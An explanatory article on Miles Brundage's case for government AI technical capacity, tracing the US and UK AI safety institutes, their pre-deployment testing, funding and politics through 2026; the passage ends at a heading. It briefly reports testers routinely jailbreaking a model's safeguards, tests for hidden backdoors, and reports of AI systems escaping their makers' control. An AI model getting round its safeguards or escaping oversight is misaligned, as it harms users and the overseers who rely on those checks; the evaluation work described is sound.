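# Miles Brundage on government AI safety institutes and state technical capacity

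## Who Miles Brundage is and what government AI institutes do

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who argues that governments need their own technical experts to judge the most capable AI systems. He worked from 2018 to 2024 at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and now directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. His argument bears most directly on AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023. Brundage has written about the two institutes only a few times, mostly in a sentence or a paragraph, so his remarks are best read alongside his wider work on how prepared companies and governments are for more powerful AI.

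The systems at issue are called frontier AI, which Brundage and his co-authors define as general-purpose AI no more than about a year behind the most capable systems. Private companies build nearly all of these systems and, before a release, know much more about a model than outsiders do.

### Career

Brundage studied political science at George Washington University and then worked for two years at the Advanced Research Projects Agency – Energy, the part of the US Department of Energy that funds early-stage energy technology. From 2016 to 2018 he was a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity. In 2019 he finished a doctorate at Arizona State University in the human and social dimensions of science and technology. He had already moved to OpenAI by then, according to the dates on his website.

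Miles Brundage described his work at OpenAI in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, the October 2024 essay announcing his departure. He joined as a research scientist on the Policy team, became Head of Policy Research, and ended as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He writes that his teams started the company's external red teaming programme, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave before its release, and drove the first several of its system cards, the documents that set out a model's tests and known risks. Much of this work resembles what a government tester does, but Brundage did it with the access of an employee of the developer.

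In the same essay he used "AGI readiness" as shorthand for being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially, though he finds "AGI" an overloaded term that suggests a single threshold. He came to distinguish OpenAI's readiness to handle such systems from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating OpenAI and its competitors. He judged that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready, but he treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. A government's ability to test AI is part of the world's readiness, and he thought he could do more to improve the world's readiness from outside the industry. He also wanted to publish more freely, and he granted that people are right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake.

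He went on to lead AVERI. He is also a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. According to IFP's *Miles Brundage*, he works there on how governments can speed up beneficial AI and make society more resilient to advances in the technology. He also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act, according to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank.

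### State technical capacity

State technical capacity is a government's own ability to understand and test AI systems without relying on the developer's word. Brundage more often calls it government "capacity". It requires staff, computing power and access, which are worth considering separately because a government can acquire them at different times and from different sources.

Expert staff are the engineers and scientists who can build a test and tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a badly built test. Computing power lets them run a model through hundreds of tasks, many times over. Access means being able to test models before their public release. Anyone can pay to test a model once it is on sale, but only the developer can give access to an unreleased one. Legal authority is the power to demand information or testing, or to act on the results. It differs in kind from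 the other three because the power to demand documents does not help an official understand them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Department of Commerce that administers export controls on advanced AI chips, could block shipments but had too few staff to keep track of those it allowed. In his October 2024 essay, Brundage called it severely understaffed and underfunded, and asked Congress to fund it properly so that the government would know where exported chips ended up. An AI safety institute usually has the opposite problem, because it has staff who can examine a model but needs the developer's permission to do so.

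### How an institute tests a model

The process begins with an agreement, such as those the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) announced with OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on 29 August 2024. Both were memoranda of understanding. According to NIST's notice, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The parties would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

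Two months later the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a limited period of access. *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), their technical report, describes the process. Staff first ran trial versions of their tests on a few tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the set-up that had held the model back. They adjusted the prompts and software environment to remove those faults, then ran the full set and reviewed the results, correcting a few bugs in the tasks along the way. The early rounds matter because a user has time to learn how to get the best out of a model, so a test without that preparation would understate what the model can do.

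The tests covered biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Some were questions with known answers. In others the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. At each step, the testing software sent the model a description of the task, the available tools and a record of every step so far. The model generated some reasoning and a proposed action. The software ran that action in an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the next prompt. This continued until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

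The results depended heavily on the testers' choices. In biology, the American staff gave the model multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research, and without tools it fell well short of human experts in every category except reading data tables. When they gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testers without the skill to connect the model to that software would have reported only the first, more reassuring result.

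Small samples are another difficulty. The new model solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (32.5 per cent), and the best of the older models used for comparison solved 14 (35 per cent), according to the institutes' summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The standard error on such a score is about seven percentage points by the technical report's method, so the test could not rank the two models. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which were privately developed and so less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Of those at "apprentice" level, the new model solved 36 per cent and its best rival 29 per cent. The findings on safeguards were less ambiguous. Both institutes routinely got round them with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

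The last step is to report the findings. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes gave their initial findings to Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published a summary and the technical report on 19 November. Some findings stayed private, including all the British results on biology. The institutes did not judge whether the model should be released. They warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release", because the tests covered a few areas over a short time and users would probably find better techniques than the testers had.

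This is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its public release. It differs from pre-release approval, where a developer may not release a model until a government body permits it. Neither country required such approval in 2024, so Anthropic could have released the model whatever the testers found.

### The US AI Safety Institute at the end of 2024

The US institute began as an administrative decision. In the autumn of 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Department of Commerce a list of duties. Within days, the department announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it would set up an institute to support that work. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a century-old agency for measurement science and technical standards. The location suited a body that would mainly produce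 tests and guidelines. In May 2024, the department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set out plans to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and coordinate with other institutions. By then the institute also had a presence in the San Francisco area, which it meant to use for recruiting.

That October, a national security memorandum from the White House (2024) made the institute the primary point of contact between the US government and AI developers for safety testing, and ordered it to seek tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The institute had to share its findings with the developers and the president's national security adviser, and report to the president at least once a year. The memorandum assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy and classified work on cyber threats to the National Security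 Agency. It described the testing throughout as voluntary, and made the order to test two models "subject to private sector cooperation".

None of this had a basis in statute. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024), an advocacy group's appeal, pointed out that the department could narrow or abolish the institute by the same kind of internal decision that had created it. The point became urgent when Donald Trump, who had campaigned on a promise to repeal Biden's order, won the November election. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* described a late bipartisan effort to make the institute permanent before he took office. Congress did not pass the bill in time. The institute survived the change of administration and, according to MeriTalk, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in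 June 2025.

In *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the Senate Commerce Committee welcomed $10 million for the institute in Congress's 2024 appropriations, partly to hire experts in red teaming and in measuring what models can do. NIST's own slides, *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), list the sum as "up to" $10 million, to be taken from NIST's existing research budget, which had just fallen from $890 million to $857 million. NIST therefore had to spend less on something else to fund the institute, which would take a little over one per cent of its research funds.

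NIST as a whole was also short of people. Its director told a congressional hearing in May 2024 that budget cuts had caused a hiring freeze, and that the institute's work would become "very, very tough" without more funding, as Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) reported. The administration requested another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work, including the institute, for 2025. The only count of the institute's scientists from this period that bears on Brundage's case is his own informal one. *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, an essay of his from a series with Grace Werner that appeared after the election, put the number of research scientists at about ten.

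### The UK AI Safety Institute at the end of 2024

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government announced that its Frontier AI Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) explained that the new body kept the taskforce's safety research and testing, while responsibility for finding public-sector uses for AI stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute is part of that department. Its founding document, the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is a policy paper presented to Parliament, so the UK AISI, like the American institute, was created without legislation.

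It had better access to computing power from the start. In its launch notice, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK Government promised the institute priority use of a new supercomputer, part of a £300 million national network called the AI Research Resource. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, now reports £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Those figures come from a page current in 2026, and the institute may well have been smaller at the end of 2024.

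By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it on tests of their most advanced systems. *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, describes three main methods. Automated benchmarks test a model on hundreds of questions to give a quick measure of its abilities. In red teaming, specialists in a given threat work through detailed scenarios with the model. In human uplift studies, which resemble medical trials, the institute gives people such as novices or computer science students the help of an AI model and measures whether they get further with a potentially harmful task. These studies come closest to testing what a government wants to know, which is whether a model makes dangerous people more dangerous, but they also take the most organising.

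The institute's tests give ministers evidence to help them decide whether to step in. Ilott and Leung insisted that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. The government planned to establish the institute in law, which the institute's leaders expected would give it more power and independence. At the end of 2024 this had not yet happened, and the institute could ask a developer for an unreleased model but had no law of its own that let it demand one.

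## The argument that governments need their own AI experts

Brundage's October 2024 essay has no single passage that argues for government expertise from start to finish. The pieces lie scattered through his answers about why he left OpenAI, what he thought of AI policy and what he hoped to research next. Put in order, they run roughly as follows:

1. AI is improving very quickly, and policymakers need to act sooner.
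2. Companies' interests differ from society's, and people discount companies' warnings as hype.
3. Outsiders cannot readily check whether a company's systems are safe.
4. Governments lack the expertise to judge for themselves.
5. So Congress should properly fund the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Most of this is close to Brundage's own wording. The claim that governments lack expertise is partly an inference. The word "so" is too, because he offered the call for funding as an example of an idea ready for action, not as the conclusion of an argument.

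The list also helps explain his judgement that neither the laboratories nor the world was ready for AGI. He wrote that their chances of being ready in time depend on companies' safety culture, how regulation changes companies' incentives, how capable AI becomes and how hard it is to make safe. A government without technical staff would struggle to write good regulation and would learn about capabilities mainly from the developers. Brundage did not mention the institute in that passage, but the connection is a reasonable inference.

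### Speed and political will

Brundage thought in October 2024 that public information was already enough to justify urgency. Two months later, after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model, Brundage (2024) wrote in *Time's Up For AI Policy* that within a few years companies would almost certainly build and deploy AI that outperforms people in nearly every cognitive domain. He admitted that he had no airtight argument for this.

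Later events support the general claim about speed. In a 2026 report on the US institute's successor, CAISI, the Institute for Progress said Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks without human help. It also judged the federal government largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warning.

Brundage had already changed his mind about the value of forecasting AI. He once told effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time, since many sensible policies do not depend on exact dates. By 2024 he believed that most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent, citing the warnings that went unheeded before COVID. He therefore wanted quantitative tests of AI, projections from those tests, and analysis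 of what particular policies would do. On this view, government testers can help persuade ministers as well as inform them.

Some people who want stricter rules reply that governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence. If they are right, politicians would simply ignore what better experts told them. Brundage concedes much of this. He wrote in the October essay that assessment might become very rigorous while policy still moved slowly. In a later post, he suggested that the biggest bottleneck might be whether people viscerally appreciate how grave and urgent the situation is. He listed the institute's funding as one case where only awareness or political will might be missing.

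So expertise is clearly not enough. Political leaders can also keep an agency's findings from people who might be persuaded by them. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports of the order. But this does not make experts unnecessary. A government that suddenly decided to act, perhaps after an accident, would still have to know what to require of developers, and it could not hire and train testers overnight.

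### Company interests and the charge of hype

Brundage gave two reasons why companies and governments may neglect safety. One is that private and societal interests diverge, which regulation can help correct. The other is competition, in which each company suspects its rivals will cut corners to gain an advantage. It cannot see what they are doing or be sure they will keep their promises, so it has a reason to cut corners too. He granted that commercial incentives encourage safety in some ways, since customers dislike unreliable products. But he thought it irresponsible to rely on those incentives for risks that are ambiguous, novel or diffuse, or for disasters that are unlikely but very large.

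Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) makes a similar case, citing the security firm Enkrypt AI's finding that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and other harmful material. This is modest evidence, because it suggests that some developers take less care than others but does not establish how much care any of them should take. A private firm also found the problem without government help.

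Brundage observed that people often dismiss claims of rapid progress as hype when they come from industry. They have some reason to, because a company that sells AI gains from making it sound powerful. But a policymaker who discounts everything a company says will also miss its sincere warnings.

Employees may not be free to supply the missing information either. Brundage thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, but he found that OpenAI's had become too restrictive. Fortune (2024) described a related case in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

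Brundage's own remedy was to leave the industry, but his December post illustrates that leaving solves little by itself. Answering readers who thought the companies' forecasts were hype, he wrote "please, please trust me". Although he no longer worked for a developer, his readers still had to take his word for it. A government with its own testers could instead run the model and check. Brundage did not explicitly draw this conclusion, but it is probably the best reason to connect his complaint about hype with his request for public money.

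### Checking a company's claims

Suppose a company announces that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. To check this, an outsider needs to know how the company tested the model and which safeguards it uses, and may also need access to versions without those safeguards. The company has good reasons to withhold some of this, because rivals could copy it and criminals could misuse it. Brundage wanted research on how companies can credibly demonstrate safety while protecting such information. He compared the problem to arms control, where states hesitate to sign agreements if proving compliance would expose their secrets.

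In the same essay, he also wrote that there was no large gap between the capabilities inside the laboratories and those on sale to the public. He made a similar point in his December post, writing that the companies had no secret insight and that the evidence was in the open. These claims are still compatible with a need for special access. Outsiders can see from published results that AI in general is advancing, but they can't use those results to determine whether one company's safeguards work or whether its staff followed the procedures it advertises.

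The claim about a small gap is also out of date. By 2026 the Institute for Progress was arguing that competition keeps much knowledge of frontier capabilities secret, and that what becomes public tends to circulate among experts rather than reach government departments. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend America's power grids and other critical systems, had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

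Private auditors could do some of the checking if developers gave them the same access as government experts, so none of this shows that the checkers must be civil servants. Brundage later founded an organisation based on the idea of private auditing.

### What governments lack

In the October essay, Brundage directly states only once that governments are short of technical expertise, in a discussion of "AI for good", meaning projects that apply AI to social problems. He found the field well-intentioned but inefficient, largely because civil society and governments had too little technical skill. To extend this point to safety testing, a reader has to combine it with two of his other statements. He asked for the institute's funding to give the government "more capacity to think clearly about AI policy", and he described the export-control office as severely understaffed.

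*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an older paper on how governments might regulate the most capable models, makes the point more fully. Brundage, then at OpenAI, was one of its 24 authors, though according to the paper, authorship does not mean agreement with every claim. It appeared in July 2023, four months before Britain and the United States announced their institutes, so its description of the state of government is out of date.

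The paper noted that regulators at the time had little visibility into AI models, and that most of it came from outside government. It proposed four ways to improve this: voluntary disclosure by companies, disclosure required by law, audits by regulators or by third parties on their behalf, and legal protection for whistleblowers who report dangers to the authorities. All four would give officials information that they would then have to interpret.

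Anderljung and colleagues argued that the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, grows when the regulator knows much less than the industry does. This could happen without any corruption. An official who cannot interpret a test result asks the company to explain it, and gradually adopts the company's view of which results matter. The paper called for governments to prioritise building and attracting AI expertise, and described TechCongress, a programme that places technologists with members of Congress, as promising but probably insufficient.

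The same paper gives a reason to want experienced testers, not just more officials: finding out what a new model can do is often an "art", and a shallow test can give false reassurance. The biology results in the joint American and British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet supported this the following year.

### Funding the two agencies

Brundage asked Congress to "robustly fund" the US AISI but named no sum. His preference for an existing body fits his expectation that dozens of companies would have systems that could pose catastrophic risks within a few years at most. That left little time to set up entirely new institutions, so he was particularly interested in what governments could do under existing legal powers.

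His request for the Bureau of Industry and Security is based on the need to know where advanced chips go. Software can be copied endlessly, but only a few firms make these chips, and officials can detect them, count them and keep them from particular buyers. This makes chips a good point of control, provided that the bureau can afford to track them. For that, it needs investigators and enforcement staff as well as specialists in AI models.

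The Senate Appropriations Committee listed $235 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2026. Its 2027 bill, summarised in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would provide $414.2 million, 76 per cent more. Congress allowed CAISI "up to" $10 million in 2026, according to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The institute had the same ceiling in 2024.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to slides from NIST (2026). Congress had still not settled the 2027 budget in November 2026, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* noted that temporary funding would run out on 11 December.

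Some people opposed funding the institute at all. In the same month that Brundage's essay appeared, Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump administration, attacked the institute in a National Review article, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He objected that Congress had neither created the institute nor appropriated any funding for it. An authorisation establishes a body or programme in law, while a separate kind of legislation, an appropriation, provides the money.

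Winfree was right that the institute had no authorising statute but wrong about its funding, because Congress's 2024 appropriations had allowed up to $10 million for it. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the institute, acknowledged both facts. Winfree also suggested that $337 million from a rural broadband programme was helping to pay for the institute. That is more than twenty times the roughly $15 million annual budget that the Institute for Progress later calculated for CAISI, so little of it can have gone to the institute's running costs.

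A statute would fix the legal defect, and the idea has support in both parties. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, also recommends a statute and more money, partly to protect CAISI's mission from political turnover.

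Winfree urged Congress to reject any such bill, because the largest AI companies were lobbying for one and he suspected them of choosing their own regulator. He feared capture through an agency full of industry insiders, whereas Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), feared capture through an agency that knew too little to stand up to industry. Both dangers are real, and reducing one can worsen the other, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. The paper suggested partial remedies, such as rotating staff between roles and making former regulators wait before they join a company they oversaw.

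### What it would cost

The Institute for Law & AI makes a more practical objection. It argues that keeping hundreds of AI security specialists on the federal payroll at competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive", and probably impossible under current pay limits. It proposes ways to bring in outside experts quickly during a crisis, though it also calls permanent capacity important.

The Institute for Progress has estimated what a fully equipped CAISI would cost each year. Brundage is a non-resident fellow at the think tank, but the estimate is the institute's and not his. It begins with the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave to CAISI:

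| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring the field and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | 10.2 |
| **Subtotal** | **52.0** |
| Leadership and support staff (implied by the total) | 12.7 |
| Other overheads, at 10 per cent of the staff costs above | 6.5 |
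| Contracts and grants, at 10 per cent of staff costs plus overheads | 7.1 |
| Computing power, at 8 per cent of the same base | 5.7 |
| **Total** | **84.0** |

The figure for support staff comes from working backwards from the total. The think tank assumes one support post for every six to ten technical posts. Applying that ratio to the subtotal at a uniform salary would give a smaller support figure and a total of $74 million to $79 million. The published estimate of "up to" $84 million is best treated as the top of a range.

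In this breakdown, staff account for about three-quarters of the money. The estimate uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, for a total of about $350,000 per person. At that rate, the first four items would pay for roughly 150 staff. They would build tests for dangers such as hidden backdoors in foreign models, try different set-ups to get a model's best performance, and read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to find out whether it failed or the question was faulty. A limited version would cost $26 million and could run basic tests, but it would have to drop many other tasks.

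For a national government, $84 million is not a large sum, and the think tank compares it to the price of one F-35 fighter. The limits on pay are the harder part of the objection, because the estimate assumes that CAISI could fill most of its posts at federal salaries, which are well below what the leading AI companies offer, with higher pay for some senior people.

The White House memorandum *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce* allowed agencies to exceed the usual pay limits and offer basic pay of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 positions. The scheme is meant to attract engineers, investors, lawyers and financial specialists who can help secure supplies of critical minerals and other strategic materials. In May 2026 Brundage asked why there was nothing similar for AI.

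The question is fair, and neither the law nor the cost seems to settle it. The statute allows 800 such positions across the government, according to OPM, the federal personnel office, so the minerals scheme takes up at most half. If every post in that scheme paid the maximum, basic pay alone would come to $160 million a year, almost twice the estimated total cost of an equipped CAISI. Raising all 150 of CAISI's technical and policy staff to $400,000 would add about $30 million in salaries. Some could still earn more at a leading laboratory, but the gap would be smaller.

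Temporary experts could supplement a permanent staff. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a national reserve corps whose members would obtain security clearances and train together in advance. The preparation matters because even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year.

A reserve would be less useful for testing new models, because that work is continuous and depends on tests built and rehearsed beforehand. Many reservists would come from the AI companies and hold shares in them, the same conflict of interest that made Brundage want independent voices. The government would also need its own staff who knew enough to decide whom to call. The Institute for Law & AI found that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to do this quickly.

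## The US and UK institutes since 2025 and what Brundage has said of them

The US AI Safety Institute entered 2025 with about ten research scientists, by Brundage's count, and no statute protecting it. On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked the Biden order that had prompted the Commerce Department to create the institute, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. Three days later he signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The institute stayed open without a presidential order supporting it.

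### Cuts and departures in early 2025

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and NIST laid off 73 people before the summer, according to the Longterm Wiki, a compiled reference site. This is thin sourcing, and the layoff figure covers all of NIST, with no separate number for the institute. Because the institute was so small, most of the 73 probably worked elsewhere at NIST.

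The layoffs were also separate from the administration's spending plans. MacKenzie noted in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the administration's outline budget for the following year proposed to maintain funding for AI research.

Brundage seems to have published no comment on the cuts or on the institute's renaming that June, though he was writing regularly at the time. The titles of his Substack posts from January to June 2025 cover the Chinese company DeepSeek, the theft of AI models, the EU's code of practice and the idea of an international atomic agency for AI, but neither the cuts nor the renaming.

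### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, in a speech that signalled the administration's new tone. Brundage responded with *Emergency blog post*, a short piece he wrote at the airport on his way home. He picked out the parts of the speech that had been harder to predict and did not mention either institute.

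Brundage was glad that Vance had talked about protecting AI technologies and chips from theft and misuse. He wrote that security was in some respects "the new safety". In his view, people had neglected it for too long, it needed early investment because secure chips and data centres take a long time to build, and in theory both parties could support it. He thought security might have more staying power than safety, which had acquired a bad reputation in some circles.

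He also took Vance to mean that any safety rules should be light, aimed at the most extreme risks and free of capture by large technology companies, though he admitted he was inferring this. He shared some of the worry about bureaucracy and capture. But he pointed out that others besides large companies were warning of serious near-term risks, and that company staff kept issuing such warnings under an administration that gave them little incentive to do so.

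The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that same month. Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, wrote in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the institute would concentrate on national security risks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Oduro objected that this kind of narrowing left out the harms researchers had documented best.

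On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute's testing had always been voluntary.

Lutnick gave CAISI the new tasks of resisting foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American technology, securing American dominance of international AI standards, and comparing American systems with foreign ones. The old institute had promised to work with academics and civil society, but Oduro saw little room for them in CAISI, which now served as industry's primary point of contact in government.

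CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept the job of evaluating models and their security flaws, and the institute's consortium of more than 280 outside organisations survived, at least at first. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the core mission was continuing under a new name, which was mostly true of the testing. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already given the institute much the same role as primary contact for safety testing. The narrowing had also begun earlier. Oduro recalled that NIST's first workshop for the institute, in November 2023, had proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became one on safety and security.

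The British institute's renaming and CAISI's emphasis on security fit Brundage's guess that the word "security" would outlast "safety" in politics, but that does not show he liked the changes. In his post, "security" mostly meant preventing the theft of models and chips, which is a different job from testing what a model can do.

### Flaws found and fixed

In a January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing that Brundage led, he and his co-authors credit testing by both institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before release. This judgement is more specific than his earlier call for funding.

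In September 2025, three months after the American institute was renamed, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI, in partnership with the British institute, had worked with the two companies to find security problems in their advanced systems. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of the improvements they had made as a result.

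NIST had an interest in presenting its own work well, but the companies' accounts make the story more credible, since a developer gains little by publicizing flaws that never existed. NIST's notice gives no dates for the repairs, though, so it is better evidence that testing led to fixes than that the fixes came before release. It also suggests that CAISI could still do useful technical work under its new name.

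### The agreements of May 2026

Washington's attitude changed again in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed officials. Anthropic had given about 50 companies access and wanted to increase the number to 120. The White House opposed the plan on security grounds, Platformer reported, and officials began to discuss a formal government review of new models, an idea some of them had mocked when Biden was president.

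On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give the government access to their models before release, according to X-Risk Daily's *Microsoft, Google and xAI grant US government pre-deployment access to AI models* (2026). NIST's notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, said that CAISI would evaluate the models and do related research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024, so CAISI now had agreements with five leading American developers.

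Transformer reported that later that month the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no explanation. The work seems to have continued, since two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that the center was still testing frontier models.

CAISI was having more trouble keeping a director. In April the White House had removed Collin Burns four days after he started. His experience as a researcher at Anthropic qualified him to run a team of government testers, but Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

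### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a second channel for examining models before release, and put the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, in charge of it. An analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray describes how it should work:

1. Within 60 days, a group of agencies led by the NSA develops a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and sets a threshold.
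2. The NSA's director decides which models reach it, after consulting other officials. These become "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

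The 30 days therefore end at the release to selected partners, which may come before the public release. The classified test covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the institutes have also tested for biological risks and assessed the strength of safeguards.

The order explicitly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most companies join. It also noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model will reach the threshold, because the criteria are secret.

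Within weeks the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and the public lost access to Fable. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the nominally voluntary order had become an involuntary licensing regime in practice, as the paper's author had predicted. By July both companies' latest models had received "nods from the government" before wide release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

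The foundation was right about the effect, but it treated two separate powers as one. The administration stopped Fable with export controls, which predated the order and did not depend on it. Fable was also already public, so the government was recalling a product rather than refusing to approve one. These distinctions would probably matter little to a company waiting for permission to sell its model.

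Brundage's documented reaction is a joke, quoted in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, that Americans could no longer make fun of Europe's approach. He evidently thought the episode reflected badly on the United States, but the joke is weak evidence of what he thought of CAISI's part in it.

That part bears directly on his wider argument. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and its new director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But senior officials, business leaders and presidential advisers competed to shape the decision, and CAISI's findings apparently had little influence on it. The government had competent testers who had examined the model in time, but nobody was required to act on what they found.

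### CAISI in late 2026

Fall resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI has since been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, found that the centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing research, although Congress had begun asking why in August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

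Critics of that arrangement feared the centre would change or tone down its findings in deference to the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, and as long as the reports stay secret, outsiders have little chance of knowing whether anyone is altering them.

The president has asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He sought the pact in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. His administration has not explained how it will check that companies comply.

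In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that purpose may conflict with finding fault in one of the country's most important industries.

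### The British institute by comparison

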